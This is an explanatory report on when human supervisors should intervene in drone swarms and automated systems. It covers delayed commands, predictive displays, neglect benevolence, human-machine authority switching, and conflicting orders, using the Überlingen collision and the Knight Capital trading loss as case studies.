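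Participants could stop the robots, give them a heading, or tell them to regroup by moving towards distant neighbours and away from close ones. Each robot read the heading with a random error, which it corrected by averaging its heading with those of its neighbours every two seconds. A new heading command brought the errors back, and the robots had to start averaging them out again.

Each participant did the task three times, with different maps and in random order. One run had no delay. Another had 10 seconds of latency each way, so a command took 20 seconds to show any effect on the screen. The third had the same latency plus a display that predicted where each robot would be.

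| Average | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Target-rich area covered (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Heading commands | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Delay significantly reduced the number of targets found and the area covered. It also led participants to send fewer heading commands, because they waited to see what their last command had done. This gave the robots time to settle, and the swarm's connectivity improved. Connectivity here is zero when the swarm has split into separate groups and rises as more robots are within sensing range of one another. Walker and colleagues take this improvement as evidence of neglect benevolence, the property that delaying a human command improves the result.

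This evidence for waiting is indirect because the experiment varied the latency and let participants decide how long to wait. The delayed swarm was better connected but found fewer targets, so any benefit from waiting did not make up for the harm from the delay. The improvement in connectivity could also come partly from the timing of the measurement, because Walker and colleagues measured it at the end of each heading command, and longer commands gave the robots more time to gather.

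With the delay, participants usually sent regrouping orders before they could see the effect of the heading command, and sent only 27 per cent of them more than 20 seconds after it. Participants who regrouped the swarm after most heading commands kept it more connected but let it stray further from the intended direction. Those who regrouped it less often covered less ground, although more of their heading commands ended with the robots in agreement. Both groups found similar numbers of targets.

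A direct test would keep the latency fixed and assign people different waiting times. Theory supports waiting more firmly. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* that the effect exists for one class of systems.

The evidence for the predictive display is stronger, but Walker and colleagues go too far in concluding that it removed the harm. The display recovered about two thirds of the lost targets and half of the lost coverage. The remaining gap from the undelayed runs was not statistically significant, but with only 21 participants, a real loss could easily go undetected. Walker and colleagues also report no direct test comparing performance with and without the display at the same delay.

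### When prediction stops helping

The display moved each robot's last known position forward in a straight line at half a metre a second, for up to 20 seconds. This suited robots that moved at constant speed in an open field with no adversary. The display also had the exact length of the delay.

An enemy who knows about the delay can turn on purpose so that a straight-line prediction of their position is wrong. If a target accelerates sideways at 2 metres per second squared, the prediction is off by 1 metre after one second and by 25 metres after five, because the error grows with the square of the delay. Thirtyacre proposes a display that uses the pilot's control inputs and the aircraft's performance to predict where the pilot's own aircraft will go. This could reduce overshooting, but it would not show where the opponent will be.

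Predictions of friendly drones' positions also fail when the drones change their plan. The vehicles in the earlier search-and-destroy simulations could swap tasks without asking the operator. A display that kept extending their old courses would show them in the wrong places, and she might "correct" vehicles that were already doing what she wanted. The problem would be smaller if the drones transmitted their intended routes along with their positions, but each new plan would still reach her late.

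More elaborate displays generate the future camera image instead of moving dots on a map. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) reports that developers typically built earlier systems of this kind for structured environments and did not test the accuracy of their predictions under delay in changing scenes such as traffic. An operator may trust a realistic picture of an empty road even after a bus has pulled out.

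Jamming blocks the reports that every prediction starts from. After ten seconds without a report, a drone flying at 30 metres a second could be anywhere within 300 metres of its last known position. The display would be less misleading if it showed a growing circle of possible positions instead of a single dot. It also can't show whether all, some or none of the drones received the supervisor's latest command.

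Ukraine's National Guard has avoided radio jamming by using drones controlled through fibre-optic cable instead of radio. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones it uses, up from about a fifth. The cable carries both commands and pictures, but its length limits how far the drone can fly.

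## When to intervene: why the earliest moment is not always the best

Even over a perfect communication link, a supervisor who has decided to redirect her drones still has to choose when to do it. While she waits, the drones keep following their old orders, which may carry them away from the new goal or, by luck, to a position from which they can reach it sooner. Walker and colleagues could not determine from their latency experiment when waiting helps, but control theory gives a clearer answer, at least for simple systems.

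### Waiting time plus settling time

Suppose the supervisor's new command takes effect after w seconds. By then the drones have reached a state x(w), meaning all the positions and speeds that determine how they will move next. From there they need a settling time S(x(w)) to reach the new goal and stay within a set tolerance of it. The total is

T(w) = w + S(x(w))

Neglect benevolence exists if some delay before intervening makes the total time to settle, including the delay, shorter than it would be after intervening immediately. A five-second wait is therefore worthwhile only if it shortens the settling time after the intervention by more than five seconds.

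The proof by Nagavalli and colleagues applies to a class of linear systems, in which the response is proportional to the distance from the goal. Their co-author Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, describes the proof as covering all linear systems that settle by themselves and whose rules stay the same over time. By her definition, a system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has even one state in which an immediate command does worse than a later one, so a supervisor can't tell from the proof whether her drones are in such a state now.

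An invented example shows how much depends on the state. Two coordinates describe a flying group's formation. The slow coordinate is how far the front half flies to the left of the rear half, and the fast coordinate is how far the whole group is to the left of a road. The slow coordinate changes at a rate of 0.1 per second, so its speed in metres per second is a tenth of its remaining distance to the goal in metres. The fast coordinate's rate is 1 per second. Under the old command, the slow coordinate starts at 10 metres and is heading for −10, while the fast one starts at 0 and is heading for 10. The supervisor now wants both within 0.1 metres of 0.

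After w seconds under the old command, the coordinates are:

slow = −10 + 20·e^(−0.1w)

fast = 10 − 10·e^(−w)

After she redirects the group, the slow coordinate settles in 10·ln(|slow|/0.1) seconds and the fast one in ln(|fast|/0.1) seconds. A coordinate already within the tolerance takes no time. The group's settling time is the longer of the two.

| Wait (s) | Slow coordinate (m) | Fast coordinate (m) | Settling time (s) | Total (s) |
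|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 30.6 | 35.6 |
| 6.9 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| 8 | −1.0 | 10.0 | 23.2 | 31.2 |
| 10 | −2.6 | 10.0 | 32.7 | 42.7 |
| 11 | −3.3 | 10.0 | 35.1 | 46.1 |

If she redirects at once, the fast coordinate is already in place, but the slow one takes 46 seconds to approach zero. The old command moves the slow coordinate faster because its target is 20 metres away instead of 10, and the coordinate passes through zero without slowing to stop there. If she waits 6.9 seconds, only the fast coordinate is out of place, and it returns in 4.6 seconds. The exact best moment is slightly earlier, at 6.8 seconds, for a total of 11.4 seconds, because the slow coordinate can cover its last few centimetres while the fast one returns.

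To settle within 30 seconds, the group must change course between 5.9 and 7.9 seconds after the start. If the supervisor waits more than 11 seconds, the result is worse than if she had acted at once. If she needs ten seconds to react even at her fastest, as in the earlier table of intervention times, the group would settle after 42.7 seconds, and she would gain very little from the delay. If the link takes a second to carry the command, she has to send it a second earlier.

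Suppose the old command was taking the slow coordinate to +20 instead of −10. Redirecting at once still takes 46.1 seconds, but waiting 6.9 seconds first brings the total to 57. Most of the increase is the wait itself, and the other four seconds are extra settling time, because the slow coordinate has moved to 15 metres in the meantime. If the group has already reached its old formation and is holding it, waiting only adds delay. The most important factor here is whether the old command is moving the slow coordinate towards the new goal.

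Waiting helps partly because the supervisor has only one command, which she can either give or withhold. If she could control the coordinates separately, she would keep the fast one at zero, let the slow one run, and redirect it as it arrived. The group would then settle in about 6.8 seconds. Engineers who find strong neglect benevolence in a swarm might do better to give operators finer commands than to train them to wait.

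### Finding the right moment

Nagavalli and colleagues also developed an algorithm that calculates the best input time, and they suggest that automated aids could use it because people are poor at estimating that time. For a linear system, a computer can project the old motion forward, calculate the total time T(w) for many possible waits w, and choose the wait with the smallest total. It can stop searching once the wait alone exceeds the smallest total found so far.

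A calculation like this needs an accurate model of the swarm. If the true rate of the slow coordinate were 0.08 instead of 0.1, redirecting at the calculated 6.8 seconds would take 41.5 seconds in total, compared with a best possible time of 13 seconds. Redirecting at once would take 57.6 seconds, so waiting would still help, but most of its potential benefit would be lost.

Sycara describes a simulation in which robots were changing formation in a room. The best time for the input was 20.6 seconds, and an input at 10.0 seconds came too early. In another of her examples, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, whereas all of them arrived after a delayed command. Splitting the swarm is worse than slow settling, because robots that lose contact with the group may never rejoin it. A student working with Nagavalli and colleagues also demonstrated the effect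 outside simulation, using TurtleBots, small wheeled research robots, which moved from a square into a line. The student reported no times, so we can't judge the size of the effect from this demonstration.

*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people can find the best moment by eye. Participants watched a robot swarm change shape and chose when to divert it to a different shape. They learned to approximate the calculated optimal timing. Displays helped when they showed the swarm's consensus variables, which are the quantities that the robots bring into agreement by exchanging information with their neighbours.

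It makes sense that the display matters. According to Sycara, people recognise a group partly by its common movement, and a swarm switching between formations gives them few such cues. In the worked example, the swarm is 10 metres from the new goal in a straight line at the start and again after 6.9 seconds, but it takes ten times as long to settle from the first position. A supervisor watching a map would see a group that had drifted to the left of the road and seemed no closer to the goal. A separate line for the slow coordinate would show her when to act.

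Learning roughly when to intervene may not be enough here, because redirecting the swarm one second late raises the total time from 11 to about 29 seconds. People also need practice to learn the timing, and a commander may get only one attempt with a particular swarm and goal.

Choosing the moment becomes harder when the supervisor wants a sequence of behaviours, such as gathering, moving and spreading out. How long the swarm should gather depends on what it will do next, and the best next behaviour depends on how far it has gathered. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of Nagavalli's doctoral thesis describes an algorithm that chooses the order and durations together, but only for behaviours in which robots reach agreement with their neighbours. The thesis also shows that an adversary can shift the point on which the whole swarm agrees just by changing when some robots update their information.

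### Robots that work separately

Robots that don't coordinate with one another usually perform worse when nobody attends to them. Researchers measure their neglect tolerance, which Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall define in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* as how long a system can perform well enough without human input. Waiting to intervene doesn't help a drone stuck behind a wall. If several drones are stuck, the supervisor has to decide which to help first.

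Suppose three robots need repairs that take 10, 20 and 60 seconds. If the operator works from the shortest repair to the longest, the robots are working again after 43 seconds on average. If she works from the longest to the shortest, the average is 77 seconds. Sycara reports an experiment in which operators searched for disaster victims with several robots while fixing faults in them. Some operators had a queue with the shortest repair first, others had a queue with the oldest fault first, and others had a panel that listed all the faults.

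The shortest-first queue got faults fixed about as quickly as the panel, and limited missed victims and mental workload about as well as the oldest-first queue. But it improved performance less than scheduling theory predicted. For armed drones, the queue should probably rank faults by time to the next irreversible action before length of repair, because a quick repair can be delayed to stop a mistaken launch in time.

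### Leaving a course of action early

A well-known result in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, seems to favour intervening as soon as something better is available. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) studies courses of action that run for many steps, such as "fly to the bridge", each with its own policy and its own rule for when to stop. At each step, Q is the expected return, or total future reward, from continuing the current course and then following the overall plan, and V is the expected return from choosing a course afresh.

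An agent that drops its current course whenever the expected value of continuing (Q) is below the expected value of choosing again (V) provably does at least as well on average, from any starting state, as one that always finishes what it has begun. It does strictly better if it has any chance of reaching a point where it makes such a switch.

If flying on to the bridge is worth 6 and choosing again is worth 8, turning away gains 2 and leaves everything before it unchanged. The same holds at every later step. In one example, an agent navigating by a series of landmarks arrives sooner because it cuts the corners, turning towards the next landmark before it reaches the current one.

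This is consistent with neglect benevolence. In the formation example, finishing the old manoeuvre and then reaching the new goal takes 99 seconds (53 plus 46). Interrupting at once takes 46.1 seconds. The theorem guarantees that this beats the original plan, but not that it is the best time to interrupt. If the plan already includes a redirection after 6.8 seconds, carrying on takes 11.4 seconds in total, and the same comparison of Q with V favours waiting. Supervisors would go wrong only if they assumed that a course they don't stop now must run to its end.

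The guarantee depends on the assumptions that switching carries no penalty and that the agent has the correct values of Q and V. These assumptions are often false in practice.

### What a switch costs

Taking over from a machine costs a person attention and can disturb the task. In Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, a person and a machine share a single goal, and only one of them controls the system at a time. Let v_A be the expected future cost if the machine keeps control, v_H the expected future cost if the human has it, h the cost of a human attempt to take over, and p the probability that the attempt succeeds. Trying is better than leaving the machine in control if

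v_A − v_H ≥ h/p

because she pays h for certain but gains the difference only with probability p. If h is 4, a reliable override with p = 0.9 is worth trying once human control would save 4.4. With p = 0.3, it has to save 13.3. A supervisor who takes over as soon as her own control looks slightly better is therefore acting too early.

The machine can also ask to hand over at the same moment, which makes the transfer certain but adds a penalty a. Acting alone is better than this joint handover only if the saving is no more than a/(1−p). Both conditions can hold only if p is at least h/(h+a), which is 0.636 for the values in the paper's first simulation (h = 0.35 and a = 0.2). In that simulation, overriding became worthwhile only when p reached about 0.68, and at p = 0.9 it was the best choice in 32 of 40 steps.

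The rule as printed appears to be incorrect below the threshold. With the same costs and p = 0.4, it calls for a joint handover once human control would save more than 0.33, although the handover costs 0.55. A direct comparison of the options shows that the machine should keep control until the saving reaches 0.55.

The costs also create a range in which neither controller should hand over to the other. Once the human has control, she should return it only if the machine's expected future cost is lower than hers by at least h + a. Without this range, two controllers of similar quality would switch whenever the estimates changed slightly, adding a cost each time.

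*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) illustrates the effect of a bad switching rule with a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. The drone descended to a target height over three seconds under each of four rules. One rule gave the simulated human control whenever the error rose above a fixed limit and took it back when the error fell below that limit.

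| Rule | Total cost | Average switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine only | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human only | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Switch when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Calculated policy | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Calling in the human when the error was large did worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary transitions, but the calculated policy switched about twice as often and had the lowest cost. The timing of the switches seems a better explanation than their number. In this model the cost of taking over grows with the square of the error, which is plausible for a person who has to take over a drone that is already far off course. A rule that waits for a large error therefore switches to the human when that cost is high.

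The calculated policy cost 6 per cent less than human control alone and 11 per cent less than machine control alone, a modest gain given that all the costs were known in advance. The human was also simulated, by a program with a fixed schedule of attentiveness. In this second paper, p is the probability that the human will use her authority to override, which someone would have to estimate in a real system.

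Banik and Hovakimyan propose counting how often the operator overrides the machine while it is in control and hasn't asked to hand over. This could mislead, since an operator who never intervenes because the machine makes no mistakes would get the same estimate as one who has fallen asleep. Considering only the occasions that called for an override would be more informative, but someone would first have to identify them.

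### Acting on wrong estimates

Suppose carrying on is worth 10 and the alternative is worth 9, but the supervisor's estimate of the alternative is off by 2, equally likely to be too high or too low. Half the time she estimates it at 11 and switches to the worse course. If she checks four times and the errors are independent, the chance that she switches at least once is 94 per cent. Checking more often therefore makes a mistaken switch more likely, which may have added to the harm in the experiments where operators had to consider a new plan every 30 seconds.

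She can avoid this mistake by switching only when the alternative looks at least 2 better, but she will then miss some real improvements. For example, an alternative worth 11 would look like 13 or 9, so she would have only an even chance of taking it at each look.

A margin doesn't help against an error that is the same every time the operator looks. Ashcraft and colleagues simulated a swarm modelled on honeybees, which explores several sites and tries to settle on the best one. In one test, the operator kept directing robots towards the best site, not knowing that traps surrounded it. The swarm lost at most 21 per cent of its robots when the operator's influence was weak and only attracted robots already exploring nearby, but at least 80 per cent when the influence was stronger and also sent robots out from their base.

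The stronger influence also let the operator push the swarm to any site, however bad. A swarm that resists its operator limits the damage from her mistakes, but it would also resist her good commands. This compromise is reasonable for choosing a search area, where the robots may have better information than she does, but it would be a bad one for an order to stop an attack.

### When the next action is irreversible

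Settling time, T(w), doesn't account for what the drones hit before the formation settles, so it is the wrong measure when their next action cannot be undone. If the group in the worked example will release a weapon after five seconds, it doesn't matter that waiting 6.8 seconds would save 35 seconds of manoeuvring.

The supervisor should therefore compare only waits that end before the point of no return. If her command takes one second to arrive and two more to take effect, she must send it within two seconds, and the formation will settle after about 36 seconds instead of 11. Waiting is worse when she doesn't know when the release will come, which is often the case. With a 2 per cent chance of release in each second, a wait of 6.8 seconds carries a 13 per cent risk that a weapon is released before the drones change course.

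The operator may be able to avoid choosing between intervening now and waiting by splitting the command. A veto on weapon release doesn't change how the drones fly, so the formation needs no time to settle afterward, and delaying the veto gains nothing. She could block the release at once and redirect the formation later, at the best moment. This works only if the drones have separate controls for movement and weapons, and if the veto stays in force when the new route arrives.

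The theorem on leaving a course of action can account for irreversible harm, because Q and V can include a very large loss for hitting the wrong target. Banik and Hovakimyan's override rule can do the same. Even if an override has only a 10 per cent chance of getting through, so that the loss it would prevent must be ten times the loss from trying, preventing an attack on a bus easily justifies the attempt. But both calculations then depend on the probability of a rare disaster, which is among the hardest quantities to estimate correctly.

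Stopping can be irreversible too. Suppose a supervisor halts an interception to check whether the target is a civilian aircraft. If it turns out to be a missile, it may be out of reach by the time she lets the defence continue. She therefore has one deadline for stopping a mistaken launch and another for allowing a necessary one, and the second may pass before she knows what the target is.

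## Reversed and conflicting commands

A supervisor who halts an interception to check the target, and then lets it continue, has reversed her own command. This delays the interception by the seconds she spent checking, plus the time the interceptor needs to regain its speed and course. A colleague can cause the same delay by giving an order that contradicts hers.

### What a reversal costs

Suppose twelve drones have flown east for 20 seconds at 30 metres a second when the supervisor calls them back. If they can brake and accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, they take 10 seconds to stop and another 10 to reach full speed westwards, which brings them back to where they were when the command arrived. The flight home takes 20 seconds more. They pass their starting point a minute after they left it, having used battery charge and accomplished nothing. At twice the speed, the turnaround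 alone would take 40 seconds.

The command may also reach some drones later than others. If seven drones receive it at once and five receive it eight seconds later, those five start turning 240 metres further east, and the group comes home in two parts 480 metres apart. During those eight seconds, some drones follow the old order and the rest follow the new one, which can be worse than all of them following either order. In Walker and colleagues' latency experiment, a target counted only if six robots detected it together, so five stragglers could not have found one. Those robots also averaged their headings with their neighbours'. If half of such a swarm had an order to go north and half to go east, it could settle on north-east, a direction nobody had ordered.

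A French army corps had all of these problems on 16 June 1815, two days before Waterloo. The Count d'Erlon was leading about 20,000 men to join Marshal Ney at Quatre Bras when an order redirected them towards Napoleon's battle at Ligny, about ten kilometres away. Historians still dispute who was responsible for it. As the corps approached Ligny, the French there mistook it for an enemy force, and Napoleon delayed his main attack. Ney then called d'Erlon back. D'Erlon left part of his force near Ligny and marched the rest to Quatre Bras, arriving after the fighting had ended. None of his men fought at Ligny or Quatre Bras, though the corps could have helped in either battle.

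### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two instructions conflicted for 36 seconds at Überlingen in southern Germany. A Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing freighter with two pilots were crossing at 36,000 feet, and one controller in Zurich was handling both. He was also guiding a third aircraft from another workstation while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines.

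Both aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. TCAS first warns a crew of nearby traffic. If a collision threatens, it advises them to climb or descend, and the units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew goes up and the other goes down. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, gives the sequence:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
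|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS sounds "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 33 | A Tupolev copilot points out the advice to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper |
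| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down again |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed the first TCAS advice accurately.

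The order in which the instructions arrived probably decided what the Tupolev crew did. They were already starting to descend on the controller's instruction when TCAS advised a climb, so following it meant reversing a manoeuvre they had just begun. The BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The pilot seems to have hesitated for three seconds, until the controller's second order led him to continue the descent, which was the wrong choice. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, so he was not knowingly overruling it. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds.

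The Tupolev still had time to switch from descending to climbing when the controller repeated his instruction. It was descending at about 1,500 feet a minute. If the pilot had responded after five seconds and pulled up with a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, as TCAS assumes, the aircraft would have sunk about another 160 feet and regained that height 16 seconds after the repeated instruction. It could then have climbed about 320 feet more in the remaining 13 seconds, while the Boeing continued down.

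The crew's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice in one passage but described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions in another. International rules left room for the pilot's own judgement. In October 2002, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS advice, whatever the controller said before, during or after it, unless following it was too dangerous. International procedures have since adopted this priority. The main argument for it is coordination, because a controller's order may be sensible for one aircraft and still send it the same way as the other, whose crew is following TCAS.

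A priority rule works only if people follow it in the few seconds available. Squawk7777 (2013), a user of a pilots' forum, reposted a news summary of a Swiss report on a near-collision near Bern in June 2011. One crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions, and the aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. A forum post is a weak source, but larger samples show the same problem. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar report in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* that most pilots monitored around Boston failed to respond promptly and correctly, and that a relatively high percentage moved in the opposite direction.

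### When TCAS reverses its own advice

If one crew does the opposite of what TCAS advises, the other crew can still escape by changing direction. The version of TCAS on both aircraft at Überlingen, Version 7, could reverse its advice, but only under four conditions:

- At least nine seconds had passed since the first advice.
- At least four seconds remained before the predicted collision.
- The predicted gap was larger in the new direction than in the old one, and more than 100 feet.
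- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The designers of TCAS II wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would make crews trust the system less. At Überlingen, the time limits allowed a reversal for only 23 seconds. The requirement for a minimum height separation was probably the obstacle, because the aircraft started about 50 feet apart in height and then descended together. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, describes other cases in which Version 7.0 failed to reverse because two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other.

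Pilots also need time to act on a reversal. The calculation below assumes that both aircraft are descending at 1,500 feet a minute, with the Boeing 50 feet lower, when TCAS issues a climb command to the Boeing. For changed advice, TCAS is designed for a response within 2.5 seconds and a harder pull than for initial advice, at 0.35 g. The Boeing then climbs at 1,500 feet a minute while the Tupolev keeps descending.

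| Time left at the reversal | Boeing's position when the paths cross |
|---|---|
| No reversal | 50 feet below the Tupolev |
| 5 seconds | 15 feet below |
| 7 seconds | 64 feet above |
| 10 seconds | 214 feet above |
| 15 seconds | 464 feet above |

A reversal issued with 5.5 seconds left would bring the Boeing to exactly the Tupolev's height. Reversing leaves a wider vertical gap than not reversing only if at least 6.7 seconds remain. A minimum time alone is therefore not enough, and TCAS also has to predict the gap. A pilot who took 5 seconds to respond instead of 2.5 would need the reversal 2.5 seconds earlier for the same result.

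Eurocontrol had developed a change to the reversal logic before the Überlingen accident. Its simulation showed that with this change, TCAS would have reversed its advice, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing crew had obeyed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes a later proposal, CP112E, made in 2004 after further observations in Europe.

CP112E relaxes the requirement that the aircraft already be some distance apart in height. It also has each unit check whether its own aircraft is following the advice. If not, the unit predicts the aircraft's path from its actual motion rather than from the pilot's expected compliance. In a case like Überlingen, the advice can then change to "descend" for the crew already descending and to "climb" for the other. Version 7.1, which introduced this kind of monitoring, is now mandatory in European airspace, according to the aviation-safety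 article *TCAS II version 7.1*.

Zeitlin and colleagues compared Version 7 with CP112E in simulation runs of at least a million encounters each. They counted a near-collision when two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The table gives near-collisions with TCAS as a percentage of those without it.

| Airspace model | Both crews follow TCAS | Only one does, Version 7 | Only one does, CP112E |
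|---|---|---|---|
| US | 2.3 | 9.7 | 8.1 |
| European | 2.0 | 23.1 | 20.2 |
| International | 1.0 | 42.2 | 32.0 |

When both crews followed the advice, the two versions gave the same percentages to one decimal place. When one crew didn't, CP112E helped, but far less than that crew's compliance would have. In the European model, CP112E's better reversals lowered the figure from 23.1 to 20.2 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent when both crews complied.

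The benefit was larger in simulated encounters chosen to resemble Überlingen, where CP112E prevented 46 per cent of the near-collisions that occurred with Version 7. At the lowest altitudes it prevented only 24 per cent, because TCAS gives its first advice there 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach, which leaves little time to detect that a pilot isn't complying. If pilots responded slowly, the overall reduction was about 10 per cent.

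Reversals also cause some near-collisions that would not otherwise happen. The old logic would be slightly safer if more than about 99 per cent of crews obeyed TCAS, but judging by the Boston data, far fewer do.

The rate at which such encounters lead to a collision is much less certain. Zeitlin and colleagues estimated one collision every four years in Europe with Version 7, but they extrapolated from two incidents at one airline. Their confidence interval for the rate of incidents corresponds to a range from about one collision a year to one in 30 years.

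### Advice computed in advance

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces most of these hand-written conditions with a calculation. Its designers modeled how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and assigned a large penalty to a near-collision and much smaller penalties to an alert or a reversal. A computer worked out beforehand which advice has the lowest expected penalty for each combination of heights, speeds and time remaining, and the unit on the aircraft looks up the advice in the resulting tables.

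An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a reversal. Suppose keeping the current advice leaves an 8 per cent risk of a near-collision, and reversing it leaves 3 per cent. If the penalty is 100 for a near-collision and 2 for a reversal, the expected penalties are 8 for keeping the advice and 5 for reversing it, so reversing is better. If designers raised the reversal penalty to 6 because crews found reversals disruptive, the system would keep its current advice. Designers have to choose these penalties instead of a nine-second minimum.

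The new system also treats the pilot's response time as uncertain, so its advice can allow for slow pilots as well as quick ones. If a manoeuvre works only when the pilot responds within four seconds, a model with a fixed five-second delay predicts that it will always fail. A model that gives the pilot a one-in-five chance of responding in each second has the same average delay, but predicts that the manoeuvre will work 59 per cent of the time. It also predicts that 11 per cent of pilots will still not have responded after ten seconds.

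Simulations by the developers of ACAS X found fewer near-collisions and fewer alerts than with TCAS. As with CP112E, the result depends on simulated pilots behaving like real ones. If the model underestimated how often crews do the opposite of what they are told, the tables would not be optimal for real crews. A fixed condition such as the nine-second minimum is cruder, but an engineer can read it and see exactly when it would block a reversal.

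### Undoing the wrong change at Knight Capital

TCAS reverses its advice based on a prediction of where both aircraft will go. In August 2012, staff at the US stockbroker Knight Capital reversed a change to the firm's trading software without knowing what was wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the reversal made the losses grow.

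Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In the days before 1 August, staff installed new code for a retail trading programme on seven of its eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained an old function called Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. The function had originally stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the step that counted them without retesting Power Peg.

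When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders without limit. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

While the software was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. If the orders were spread evenly, the share that went wrong rose from one in eight to all of them. The SEC doesn't say how much of the final loss of more than $460 million came after this step.

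The staff restored the old code while flagged orders kept coming in, a combination that had never been safe. Power Peg had done no harm for years because nobody was using the flag that activated it. Undoing the last change is usually sensible because it returns a system to a state that used to work, but here the orders had changed as well as the code, and the staff reversed only the code change.

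Knight's staff could have disconnected the software from the market without knowing the cause of the problem. They had to find the cause before they could install the new code on the eighth server or stop the flagged orders. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the software. Its system had sent 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but they were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

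Even an immediate disconnection would not have reversed the trades already made. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short. Similarly, a force that recalls its drones after an attack cannot undo the attack's effects. Knight's failure was a civilian accident with scripted software, but a drone group could fail in the same way if its operator restored old software on some drones while the others kept sending messages that the old version misread.

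### Several people directing swarms

Orders can also conflict when several people give them. In *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms*, Grosh and Goodrich (2020) simulated operators who each had their own swarm and had to choose sites for the swarms to occupy. If two swarms chose the same site, it counted only once, so the operators needed to coordinate.

In one arrangement, the operators reported to a leader, who assigned the sites. In the other, they worked as a team without a leader, shared what they knew, and announced which site they intended to take. If two announcements conflicted, the earlier one took precedence. Grosh and Goodrich expected the team to cope better when messages were slow and each operator could send only a few. The simulations generally supported this.

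The hierarchy needs fewer messages in principle. With six operators, it needs ten messages (five reports to the leader and five assignments), while a team in which everybody informs everybody else needs 30. But every report has to pass through the leader, so a delay there affects everyone.

Operators can resolve a conflict without a leader by giving priority to the earlier announcement, but not immediately. Suppose one operator claims a site, a second claims it two seconds later, and messages take five seconds to arrive. The second operator acts on her claim for three seconds before she learns of the earlier one. If her swarm has already set off, she has to reverse it.

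Computer programs took the place of human operators, and they always respected an earlier claim. Real people might miss or dispute one. Each operator also directed a separate swarm. Two people directing the same swarm would have a worse problem, because their orders could split it as well as duplicate work. The robots ignored an operator's site recommendation about two thirds of the time. Ignoring some commands might reduce the conflict, but it would also make it harder to tell whose order the robots were following.

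### What the remedies cost

A fixed priority tells people in advance which instruction to follow, so they don't have to debate it with 33 seconds left. But it also means they follow the preferred source even when it is wrong. Pilots can accept this for TCAS because its advice lasts only seconds and, at worst, usually means an unnecessary climb or descent. Giving a machine's advice the same priority in air defence would be much harder to justify, given that Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. A better rule for weapons might be that anyone on the supervising team can stop an attack, but only one person can restart it. This would prevent a disagreement from ending in a strike, but it would also lead to more mistaken halts, some of which could let a real missile through.

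If one person had held sole authority and everyone had respected it, d'Erlon would have been spared his march. But a sole authority may be unreachable, as Zurich was before the Überlingen collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe received an alert about the two aircraft 128 seconds before the collision. The rules required them to coordinate with Zurich before acting outside their own area, and they telephoned eleven times without getting through. An ordinary descent begun as late as 103 seconds before the collision would have kept the aircraft properly separated. The BFU nevertheless concluded that Karlsruhe was right not to broadcast a warning, because this would have added to the confusion. A single authority therefore needs a deputy who takes over when nobody can reach it, and everyone must know when the deputy has taken over.

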